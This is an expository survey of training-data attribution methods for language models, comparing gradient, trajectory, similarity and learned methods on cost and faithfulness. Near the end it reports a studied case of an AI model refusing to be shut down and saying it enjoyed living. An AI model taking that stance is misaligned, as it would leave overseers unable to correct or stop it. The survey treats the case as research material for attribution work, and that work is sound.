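TracIn, a method from 2020, leaves out M. It multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the passage's and query's gradients at each of several checkpoints, then adds up the results. The sum estimates how much training on the passage lowered the query's loss at the time, whether or not the improvement lasted. TracIn requires a gradient for every passage at every checkpoint, so ten checkpoints take about ten times as much computation as a gradient index of the finished model. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested a gradient product from a single checkpoint on small language models that were learning arithmetic, and found that its agreement with retraining was close to zero.

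In-Run Data Shapley computes its scores while the model trains. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, gives each contributor the average of what it adds to a result over all the orders in which the contributors could join. The method divides each step's change in the query's loss among the passages in the batch and adds up each passage's shares over the run. In the simplest version, a share is again the learning rate times a dot product of gradients. The developer stores only the scores but must choose the queries before training starts, so the method cannot explain an output someone asks about later. The scores also divide credit for what happened in the run and don't predict what would happen if a passage were missing.

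SOURCE, from 2024, keeps M but simplifies it by cutting the run into a few segments and treating the curvature and learning rate as constant within each one. For a segment of *K* steps, M is then roughly (I − ηH) raised to the power *K*, which requires one estimate of the curvature per segment instead of one per step. Each segment still requires much of the work of an influence function. Lee and colleagues left SOURCE out of their comparison because it exceeded their computing budget, even though their largest model had only 152 million parameters.

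### Data value embedding

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* introduced data value embedding, which computes every part of SGD-influence except the query's gradient in advance. During training, the program saves a compressed gradient for each passage. It then works backwards from the last step, estimating curvature from the saved gradients:

embedding of *z* = ηₛ × (gradient of *z* − sum over later passages of [gradient of *z* · later gradient] × later embedding)

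A query then requires only a dot product with each embedding. The formula also shows how later data can erase a passage's influence. If later passages have similar gradients, the sum is large and little of the original effect remains. For example, an early passage about quantum computing keeps more influence if few later passages cover the same subject.

In one test, the query was an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game. After GPT-2's first pass through its training data, a similar passage about war history scored highest. After the second and third passes, the original passage scored highest. A reader would probably have called the first result a mistake, although later training could explain it.

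The embeddings for Pythia-410M, a language model trained here on 1% of the Pile corpus, took up 171 gigabytes, about the same as a LoGra index. The program processed 668 passages per second, compared with 42 for LoGra, because it reused gradients from training instead of computing new ones. This speed excludes the time spent saving those gradients during the run. At the same compression, embeddings for the full corpus would take up about 17 terabytes.

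The scores for this model fell into three phases. Passages from the first 2,000 or so steps strongly influenced the final model, passages from the long stretch that followed had little influence, and influence then rose gradually towards the end. The early steps mattered because gradients were large at first and shrank quickly. Selecting data carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the benefit of doing so throughout, which suggests the phases are real.

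The direct evidence of faithfulness comes from much smaller models. On a small image network, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured effect of removing an example from the last of ten passes through the data, and 0.68 with the effect of removing it from all ten. That network was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The method treated the language models as though they had been too, although they were trained with the AdamW optimiser.

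### Why AdamW needs its own formula

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined how much such mismatches matter. They divide the errors of trajectory-based methods into three kinds:

- Config-level errors occur when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developer used. The optimiser, the batches, the data order or the learning rate schedule may be wrong.
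- Algorithm-level errors come from approximations, mainly the same kind of straight-line estimate that influence functions use.
- System-level errors come from rounding and from processors that give slightly different results each time. They affect retraining too, and were small in the tests.

A training log is enough to get the batches, data order and learning rates right, but the optimiser is harder. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which sets the size of the parameter's update. Averaging the gradients spreads a passage's effect over several later steps, and the division makes that effect depend on the rest of the batch.

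Suppose the first batch contains two passages whose gradients for one parameter are 3 and 1. Under SGD, removing the passage with gradient 3 would shrink the step by three quarters. AdamW divides its first step by the size of the gradient, so the parameter moves the same distance with or without that passage. Removing the passage changes only the running averages, which then affect later steps. A formula written for SGD therefore gets both the size and the timing of the effect wrong when the model is trained with AdamW.

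Deng and colleagues' corrected method, AdamW-influence, removes the passage's gradient from the batch and tracks the resulting changes in the parameters and in AdamW's two running averages. Like data value embedding, it needs one backward sweep through the run, but it uses about three times the memory and computation. Ordinary random projection doesn't work because it mixes parameters that AdamW scales separately, so the researchers kept a random subset of parameters instead. For language models, they averaged the results from ten subsets.

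They compared both formulas with actual trajectory-specific retraining, using 200 training examples for each image network and 50 for each language model. The table shows rank correlations for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
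| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The correction helped in every case and roughly doubled the correlation on both language models. The largest relative gain is misleading because the convolutional network's score at the highest learning rate rose only from almost nothing to 0.09. The formula needs to match the optimiser. When the researchers trained the plain network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the result reversed, and SGD-influence scored 0.71 compared with 0.05 for AdamW-influence.

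The Llama test was also easy. Fine-tuning on 512 examples in batches of eight took 64 steps, so it ended before the learning rate completed its planned 100-step rise to its full value. Even so, the correlation was only 0.28 at the highest setting.

### Learning rate and remaining steps

Most of the error left after the correction comes from the straight-line approximation. Removing a passage puts the model on a slightly different path, and the formula estimates later gradients on that path from the gradients and curvature on the original one. The estimate gets worse as the paths separate. A higher learning rate increases the error at each step, and the error accumulates over the remaining steps. On the image networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested when the batch was used just before the end of training.

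The errors can build up quickly. In the GPT-2 results with blocks of 256 tokens, doubling the run from 48 to 96 steps reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at the highest learning rate, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at the lowest. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* proves, under certain assumptions, that the error of SGD-influence stays bounded however long training lasts if the learning rate is low enough. The run's highest learning rate would have to be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so a run four times as long would need half the learning rate. Developers choose learning rates to train good models, and may not be willing to lower them for attribution.

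Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate which scores have large errors without retraining. For parameter *i* at step *t*, the size of the new error is roughly proportional to:

ηₜ × (‖d‖² / √vᵢ + (Hₜd)ᵢ² / vᵢ)

Here *d* is the predicted shift in the parameters from removing the passage, and vᵢ is AdamW's running average of squared gradients. The term with ‖d‖² grows as the model moves away from its original path. The other term grows when the shift changes a parameter's gradient a lot relative to its usual size. Adding up these errors over the remaining steps gives an error score for each passage.

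All of these quantities come from the original run, though each step also requires one multiplication by the Hessian. On the two image networks, the error score had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the predicted parameter shift, across 4,992 training examples. The error score indicates the likely size of an error but not its direction, so it can be used to mark a score as unreliable but not to correct it.

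### Looking a few steps ahead to choose data

These errors matter less for choosing good training data than for explaining a finished model. Deng and colleagues score each candidate example by how much it would lower the loss on a validation set *K* steps later. A larger *K* captures more of the example's effects but also adds more error. On the plain image network, the best *K* they tried was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

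They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidate instructions. Selecting these during training with AdamW-influence, looking two steps ahead, gave a test perplexity of 1.89 (lower is better). Scoring the candidates with the same method over a complete earlier run gave 1.96. SGD-influence during training gave 2.03, and TracIn gave 2.15. When they kept 80% of the candidates, the two versions of AdamW-influence gave nearly equal results, 1.93 and 1.94. A developer therefore loses little by looking only a short way ahead. An auditor who asks why a finished model gave an answer can't do this, because the relevant passage may have appeared thousands of steps before the end.

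### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids approximating the curvature or the optimiser. It works backwards through the steps of training, much as an ordinary gradient calculation works backwards through the layers of a network, using the updates the optimiser actually made. At each step, it calculates how the query's final loss depends on the weight of every example in the batch and on the state of the model before that step. The result is the exact rate at which the loss would change as each example's weight changes.

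*GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for robots, notes that a simple version would have to save the model after every step. MAGIC instead uses REPLAY, an algorithm that keeps a few checkpoints and recomputes the states between them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied this approach to models of up to 2 billion parameters.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training examples and retrained with all other random choices fixed. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned with LoRA. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. These scores are not comparable with an LDS averaged over several random seeds, because fixing the seed removes noise that limits every method. MAGIC became less accurate as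 the share of examples removed grew towards 20%, because it extrapolates in a straight line, even though it computes the slope exactly.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation per query as training the model. One run of MAGIC estimates the effect of every passage on a single query, whereas one retraining run measures the effect of a single passage on every query. MAGIC was much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for one query to the image classifier, but the computation it needs rises in proportion to the number of queries.

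*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tries to share the work between queries. Each backward run processes a weighted combination of many queries, and a program then estimates the individual scores from several such combinations. For 500 queries to a fine-tuned model with 92 million parameters, 50 backward runs gave an LDS of 0.39 and 100 gave 0.55. Running MAGIC separately for each query, which takes 500 backward runs, gave 0.995.

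MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not. A common fix is to start the attribution after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

Long runs are a more serious obstacle. Lee and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch for 30,518 steps on web text and arithmetic. As MAGIC worked backwards, the values it computed grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. At 0.4% per step, a value grows by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, far beyond the limit of about 10³⁸ for a standard 32-bit format, and 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the growth removed the overflow but didn't make the scores accurate. The LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds, and with the 12 subsets they used, these results can't be distinguished from chance.

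Over windows of 100 steps, by contrast, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99 on their 152-million-parameter model. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that attribution is most reliable over short stretches. But the ranking of individual text blocks held only for the run that produced it. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks correlated at most 0.09 with the old one.

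The kinds of data that mattered were more stable across runs. Worked arithmetic examples and simple number facts appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks at more than twice their share of the corpus, and this pattern recurred in other runs. With all worked examples removed, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so they may have helped partly by teaching that format. Still, an author paid by the score of one passage could receive a very different amount from another run on the same corpus, while a score for a whole type of data would be steadier.

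### Which records to keep

A developer has to plan for most of these methods before training starts. The table lists what each one needs besides the training data and the finished model.

| Method | Records from training | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their learning rates | A gradient for every passage at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints from each segment and the learning rates | Gradients and a curvature estimate for each segment |
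| In-Run Data Shapley | Running scores for queries chosen in advance | Gradient comparisons at every training step |
| Data value embedding | A compressed gradient for each passage at each use, the batch order and the learning rates | One backward sweep through the saved gradients |
| AdamW-influence | The same, but with selected gradient entries, plus the batch gradients, AdamW's running averages and its settings | About three times as much as SGD-influence |
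| MAGIC | The starting state, batch order, random seeds and all settings needed to repeat the run exactly | Three to five training runs per query |

If the developer didn't save the gradients, they can recover them exactly only by repeating the run, which requires the same records that MAGIC needs. The software and hardware may also have to match those of the original run, because small differences in rounding can add up over a long run.

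People outside the company seldom have any of this, though some models, such as the Pythia models, come with intermediate checkpoints and the order of their training data. For such cases, *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* describes a version of data value embedding that uses only checkpoints and treats all the training between two checkpoints as a single update. This version cannot show how passages within the same interval affected one another, and an interval may contain thousands of steps if the checkpoints are far apart.

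## When a cheaper similarity search will do

Most people who want to trace an output have neither the records of the training run nor the compute to process gradients for a whole corpus. A similarity search needs only the training text and, in some versions, the finished model. It is based on the assumption that passages resembling an output helped produce it. Different searches measure resemblance in different ways.

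### Matching words

BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, and rare words count for more. In a collection of a million passages, a word that appears in 100 of them gets a weight of about 9.2, while a word that appears in 900,000 gets about 0.1. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With a common setting, a passage of average length that uses a word ten times scores only about twice as much as one that uses it once. BM25 works well if the influential passage has the same distinctive words as the output, but it does not match synonyms such as "doctor" and "physician".

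OLMoTrace is stricter, because the words must also appear in the same order. An average response in Liu and colleagues' speed test had 458 tokens and therefore about 105,000 possible stretches of text. Comparing each of them with 4.6 trillion training tokens would take far too long. OLMoTrace instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the list is:

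1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Suppose a response contains "the cat slept". In the sorted list, this phrase would go between entries 5 and 6. The entry that shares the longest opening with it must be one of these two neighbours, so the longest match is "the cat". Finding a place in a sorted list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons, because each comparison halves the part left to search. OLMoTrace does one lookup for each token in the response and runs them in parallel.

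The system then drops matches that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half. To find the most distinctive matches, it multiplies the frequencies of each match's tokens and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. It retrieves up to ten documents per match, choosing at random if there are more, and uses BM25 to sort them by similarity to the whole conversation. The system runs on 64 virtual processors with 40 terabytes of solid-state storage.

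Liu and colleagues had a person rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. Under an early version of the settings, the first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. These ratings measure whether a document is on topic, not whether it influenced the model. Liu and colleagues treat influence as a reasonable guess when the wording matches.

### Matching meaning

Embeddings summarise meaning, so comparing them can find paraphrases. They also need less storage than gradients. Gecko, the embedding model Chang and colleagues used for comparison, produces 768 numbers per passage, while their gradient index stores 65,536. At the same precision, an embedding index for their corpus would take up about 1 terabyte instead of 87. But an embedding search, like word matching, does not use the language model under investigation.

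Hidden-state similarity compares the language model's own activations for each training passage with those for the query. The activations usually come from the last layer, and can be those at the final token or an average over all the tokens. The method assumes that if a model processes two passages alike, training on one affects its behaviour on the other.

There is some mathematical basis for this. In the layer that produces the model's predictions, the gradient for one token is the hidden state multiplied by the prediction error, which is the predicted probability of each possible token minus 1 for the token that actually came next. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore:

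(hidden state 1 · hidden state 2) × (error 1 · error 2)

Hidden-state similarity keeps the first factor but drops the second, the dot product of the prediction errors. Suppose two training sentences begin "The capital of Australia is" and end in "Canberra" and "Sydney". Their hidden states just before the last word are identical. If the model gives each city a probability of 50%, the errors are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and their dot product is −0.5. Training on either sentence therefore makes the model less likely to predict the other's ending. Including the activations for the last word makes the two sentences easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show which way each one changes the model's predictions.

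### Learning which resemblances matter

AirRep adjusts an embedding model so that similarity predicts the effect of training. According to *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), it starts from GTE-Small, an embedding model with 30 million parameters. It then trains that model on 10,000 subsets of fine-tuning examples to predict how training on a subset would change a language model's performance on other examples. After this training, AirRep can score new data without computing gradients.

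Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, also work with subsets, but replace training on them with small corrections to the model's output. Their method has three steps:

1. Assign the training passages to several hundred overlapping subsets.
2. For each subset, learn a correction, computed from the hidden states, that improves the model's predictions on that subset and leaves its other predictions nearly unchanged.
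3. For a query, apply each correction in turn and record how much the loss changes. Then find a small set of passages whose individual scores add up to the recorded changes.

The last step works only if few passages affect a query. For example, suppose exactly one of eight does. Three subsets are enough to identify it: passages 1–4, passages 1, 2, 5 and 6, and passages 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the corrections for the first and third subsets change the loss and the correction for the second does not, the passage must be number 3. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million examples in their largest experiment.

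The researchers trained some language models from scratch and fine-tuned others, then measured each method's LDS. TF-IDF is a word-matching formula similar to BM25, and LoGra is the compressed gradient method described earlier.

| Method | LDS, pretraining, 897 million parameters | LDS, pretraining, 1.38 billion parameters | Hours | LDS, fine-tuning on Alpaca | LDS, fine-tuning on FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
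| Hidden states | 0.07 | 0.07 | 24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| TF-IDF | 0.09 | 0.09 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| GTE embeddings | 0.10 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| LoGra | 0.11 | 0.11 | 52* | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| AirRep | 0.14 | not run | 116* | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| STRIDE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

\* Estimated from a partial run.

All the scores are low, and on the largest model the ordinary embedding search reached more than three quarters of STRIDE's score in less than a third of the time. For fine-tuning, however, GTE-Small was close to useless, while AirRep, the same embedding model after further training, scored above 0.2. Similarity learned from the effects of training is evidently a considerably better measure of how these examples affected the model than plain similarity of meaning.

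The near-zero LDS scores for hidden states are consistent with their success in the earlier tests on Llama 2 and Mistral. Those tests checked only whether the top example was of the expected type, and a search can easily find such an example without accurately predicting the effects of retraining, which is what the LDS measures.

STRIDE's lead also calls for some caution. Dagli and colleagues describe the corrections as imitating models trained on each subset, but they fit the corrections without training any such models. They also train the corrections so that their effects add up across passages, a pattern that raises the LDS.

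### Working backwards from the output

DABGO, the method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, measures how learning an output would affect the model's loss on each training passage, whereas the usual approach is to measure how each passage affected the output. It trains two copies of the model on the output for ten steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then computes each copy's loss on every passage in the corpus and ranks highest the passages whose losses differ most between the copies.

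The reversal works because influence is roughly symmetric. If F is a matrix of curvature estimates, a small training step on the output *q* changes the loss on passage *z* in proportion to:

∇L(z) · F⁻¹∇L(q)

Swapping *z* and *q* gives the same number, so DABGO estimates something close to an influence function. It avoids calculating a gradient for each passage. Running a model forwards takes about a third of the computation of running it forwards and backwards, so DABGO's two forward passes over the corpus take about two thirds as much as building a gradient index. But DABGO has to repeat both passes for every query, so the index takes less computation in total once there are two or more queries. DABGO also ranks passages by the absolute difference in loss, so a high rank doesn't show whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

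### Stating a fact and making the model believe it

The best evidence on what a similarity search misses comes from TrackStar, the gradient method that Chang and colleagues developed for pretraining data. It computes a score as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss for nearly all the model's parameters. For a training passage, this covers every token. For a query, it covers only the answer.
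2. Divide each parameter's gradient by its typical size, as recorded by the optimiser, so that a few parameters with large gradients do not dominate.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Correct for curvature, and reduce the weight of about 1,000 directions that are common to all the queries.
5. Rescale the result to length 1, and take the dot product of the passage's numbers and the query's.

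The correction in step 4 mixes two estimates of curvature, one from the training data and one from the queries, with 90–99% of the weight on the queries. Without it, many of the top passages only resembled the question's format, such as "is located in the following country". Step 5 removes the advantage of long passages, but scores then no longer estimate how much the loss would change, so they can rank passages but not measure each one's share of the credit.

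Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model trained twice on a 160-billion-token corpus. They compared each query with every passage instead of first selecting candidates by word matching. They also ran an easier test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where an average of 2.5 sentences stated each fact. The table shows how often the top ten results included a passage that stated the fact, and how much one extra training step on a result raised the probability of the answer.

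| Method | Wikipedia: fact stated in top ten | Wikipedia: rise in probability | Full corpus: fact stated in top ten | Full corpus: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | 0.41% | 85% | 0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 79% | 0.31% | 83% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar without step 4 | 41% | 0.71% | 39% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90% | 52% | 2.11% |

BM25 and embeddings are therefore better for finding passages that state the fact, while gradients are better for finding passages that make the model more likely to give the answer, though the test for the latter favours gradient methods. For the full corpus, another language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. A manual check found that it had misjudged about 13% of 100 passages it accepted and about 11% of 100 it rejected.

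For facts that were neither rare nor very common, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. About another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the two names involved. Some of these could support a guess. For a query about the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, for example, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. A fact-checker would reject this as a source for the answer "Dutch", but a model could reasonably have learned from it.

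A method that works in a small test can fail on a large corpus. With 300 distracting sentences per question, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401, close to its published result. With all 19.6 million sentences, this fell to 0.001. The main causes were the choice of gradient and the lack of rescaling, which had little effect in the small test.

BM25 can find more influential passages than TrackStar. DABGO's developers compared the three methods on small GPT-2-type models, using whole generated sentences as queries. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, one training step on BM25's top ten passages changed the likelihood of the generated sentence by 57% on average, compared with 78% for DABGO's passages, 8.9% for TrackStar's and 8.8% for random ones. However, the developers ran TrackStar without its correction for features common to the queries, which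 may have weakened it, and their measure counts falls in likelihood as well as rises.

For a model trained on novels and other books, embeddings did much better than BM25 (216% compared with 103%), and DABGO reached 355%. Style probably matters more for these texts than particular words do. Retraining without each method's top passages also raised the loss most for DABGO, but this check covered only four generated texts.

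### When the wording changes

BM25 has an unfair advantage in most tests of fact tracing, because the passage that states a fact usually contains the same names as the question. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduced this advantage by changing names in the training text, for example from Microsoft to Google. The model then learned a false but coherent version of the fact, and the task was to find the passages it had learned that version from.

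For Pythia-1B, a small language model, BM25 found 31% of these passages in its top 50 results, hidden states found 38%, and a comparison of rescaled gradients found 49%. For Llama 3.1-8B, BM25 found 31%, while hidden states and rescaled gradients each found 63%. Hidden states therefore matched the best gradient method on the larger model and clearly beat the other two gradient methods, although Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently beat the simpler baselines, among which they count hidden-state similarity.

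Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, made the task harder still. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, further trained nine language models on them, and then asked questions that only the articles could answer. Their collection also includes paraphrases, which count as correct results, and decoys that keep an article's topic and most of its wording but omit or change the facts needed for the answer. Some questions were plain, and others were indirect, disguised as role-play, buried in irrelevant text or reworded with a substitution code.

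The best of eleven text searches placed a correct document in the top ten for 37.3% of the questions on average. Adding evidence from the model's activations raised this to 42.3%. A ranking model trained to tell sources from decoys reached 52.2%, and its advantage was largest for the bigger language models. Such a ranker would be hard to train for an ordinary corpus, because this one learned from thousands of answers with known sources.

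Li and colleagues present their method as a search for documents that support an answer, and leave the question of which documents caused the answer to influence methods. A high rank in their test does not show that the document taught the model the fact. The models trained on an article and its paraphrases together, and the test counts finding any one of them as a success, so the results cannot show which version taught the model the fact.

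### Selecting and filtering data

Developers can judge a selection of training data by how well a model trained on it performs, so they don't need to know why each passage ranked highly. On this measure, methods that need little compute do about as well as gradient methods. Dagli and colleagues chose 1,000 of 100,000 examples for each of 66 tasks and fine-tuned a new model on each selection. Random selection scored 43.0 and TF-IDF scored 49.5, while the gradient and learned methods scored between 49.5 and 49.9.

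Jiao and colleagues found similarly small differences in pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8 on seven tests after further training on random data, and 50.3 after training on data selected with either BM25 or rescaled gradients. The gradient method took eleven times as much computation as random selection. Selecting data with a simple classifier that rates how educational a text is gave the best average, 50.6, and took only 7% more computation than random selection. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a weighted form of hidden-state similarity beat both gradient methods on all three target tasks. On one of these, a set of mathematics problems, its lead over LESS was smaller than the differences between random selections.

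Filtering out harmful examples is harder when harmless ones look similar. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the test with some conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In the table, 1 means every unsafe example ranked above all the others. A random order would score about 0.01 or less. The last three rows use Llama 3.1-8B.

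| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hidden states | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS (gradients) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Plain gradient comparison | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Hidden states gave almost perfect results until the data included refusals, which share the topic and style of unsafe examples. The refusals hardly affected the classifiers, because they classify text by whether its content is harmful. A classifier is the better choice when harm is visible in the text, but it may not be when the harm appears only in what the model learns. In emergent misalignment, for example, Quirke and colleagues' attribution did at least as well as WildGuard.

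### Using one method in place of another

People who use a search that takes little compute to pick candidates for a more accurate method assume that the two would rank passages in a similar order. Schoenegger and Roth tested this assumption by comparing twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, internal activations, embeddings and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets, covering general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and fact tracing, and compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents for each resulting model.

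Agreement across the full rankings was moderate within a family of methods and low between families, and this pattern changed little with the model or task. Only the two embedding models agreed closely. Even two gradient methods, plain gradient comparison and a version corrected for curvature, produced rankings with a negligible correlation.

The results for pairs of documents seem more encouraging. For each query, the researchers drew 2,000 random pairs and used them to train and test a simple classifier. It predicted which document in a pair one method would rank higher, based on the difference between another method's scores for the two documents. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with a low correlation across the full ranking may still agree on pairs, and so could replace each other for some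 purposes.

The two measures are more closely related than this suggests. Kendall's τ, a standard rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order differently. The classifier can also learn to reverse the order if that works better for a given query. Its expected accuracy is therefore about:

(1 + |τ|) / 2

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a τ of 0.5 or −0.5, and 65% to 0.3 or −0.3. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is close to zero, the two methods probably agree for some queries and rank documents in nearly the opposite order for others. A developer who replaced one method with the other would have to run both to find out which queries were reversed.

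The paper also examined 60 comparisons of the documents that different methods placed closest together. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a standard instruction, such as a request to adopt a persona. Gradients, hidden states and embeddings sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although their topics differ. In both, an assistant explains a limit, a similarity that word matching would miss. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a filter from the same family as the method it feeds. That limits how much computation the filter saves, since a filter for a gradient method would also have to compute gradients.

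### Choosing a method for the purpose

**To find a supporting document**, a user can start with BM25 and an embedding search, and use exact matching to find the source of a particular phrase. The user should then read the document to check that it supports the answer. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace's matches are not citations, since a document can contain the same words and say something different. If it doesn't matter whether the document was in the training data, an ordinary web search may work just as well.

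**For filtering or selecting data**, a classifier or a similarity search is a good first choice. A gradient method is worth the extra computation if the problem isn't visible in the text, or if a trial shows that it produces a better model. The trial should include a random selection of the same size for comparison, because the differences between methods are often small.

Resemblance is not enough to show that a passage caused an output. Dagli and colleagues demonstrated this by adding copies of test problems from a mathematics benchmark to a model's training data. AirRep found the copy for 90% of the problems the model had memorised and for 94% of those it had not. It was matching the text, so its results could not show whether training on the copy had affected the model. LoGra found 62% of the copies, and 74% when combined with STRIDE. LoGra and STRIDE use the model, but their scores are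 still estimates.

A claim that certain passages caused an output has to be tested by removing them from the training data, at least for a smaller model trained in the same way. A text search can find the passages to remove. If removing them changes the output much more than removing random passages does, that is good evidence for the claim, however the passages were chosen.

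## Reading the top-ranked examples and turning them into something checkable

Attribution usually produces a list of scored training passages. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues traced a response in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For their 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer talks to a crew that is about to leave it. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert who expects a snake to bite him. For their 810-million-parameter model, the top passages included one about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution and one about Israeli coalition politics. These shared little with the response except words such as "continue" and "existing".

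The table shows five more of their examples, with the influence score of each passage in brackets.

| Response | Passage for the 810-million model | Passage for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a deal that trades safety for helpfulness | A comment on parody that mentions "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | An article on designing the goals of AI agents (0.126) |
| A joke that Justin Bieber is Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions (2.570) | A satire about Brexit in Scottish villages (0.096) |
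| Solving a word problem about selling clips | A court case about clips on a lift (0.411) | An explanation of averages that counts friends (0.081) |
| Completing search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | The same kind of search written in Java (0.015) |
| A plan for making paperclips | The word "paper", repeated hundreds of times (0.910) | An article about the risks of superintelligent machines (0.075) |

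A score of 0.075 means that another copy of the passage would make the whole response about 8% more likely, if the estimate is right. In every row, the larger model's passage is easier to connect with the response, but its score is 5 to 27 times lower. The passage that makes the most sense to a reader may therefore explain very little of the response.

These examples are also tidier than a raw list of top-ranked passages. For the word problem, Grosse and colleagues skipped five of the smaller model's passages because they only repeated words such as "add". For the paperclip plan, they printed the larger model's fourth-ranked passage. They also hired crowdworkers to summarise the top passages for seven queries, and the workers found most of the passages relevant. This suggests that the passages are plausible sources, but it doesn't show that they affected the model.

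### Why the list is hard to read

Influence is spread over so many passages that the top of the list covers only a small part of it. Grosse and colleagues found that, for most queries, the 500 highest scores among 5 million passages followed a power law. Higher scores were gradually rarer, with no clear gap between the passages that mattered and the rest. Any cutoff a reader chooses is therefore arbitrary, and searching more data would probably turn up passages with even higher scores.

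This also makes it hard to draw conclusions from what the top passages lack. None of those for the shutdown and paperclip responses involved complex planning, which Grosse and colleagues took as weak evidence that the assistant was imitating text rather than planning. But they point out that if the model had learned to plan from a great many passages, perhaps none would have ranked highly.

A passage can also rank highly just because its gradient is unusually large. The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and their cosine, which measures how closely they point the same way. If the query's gradient has length 1, a passage with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.02 scores 1.0, while one with a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.4 scores only 0.8. The first passage ranks higher even though it is almost unrelated to the query, and it is likely to rank highly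 for many other queries too. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding for image models, in which the most influential examples were often outliers rather than representative images.

Negative scores are also confusing, because a passage with a negative score may be about the same topic as one with a high positive score. Grosse and colleagues suspect that many small positive and negative effects largely cancel out. If so, adding up only the positive scores would overstate how much those passages contributed.

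Even a relevant passage can be hard to interpret if only a few of its tokens matter. The passages in these experiments were about a page long. In the Nickelback post, the influence was highly concentrated on the few tokens that also appeared in the joke.

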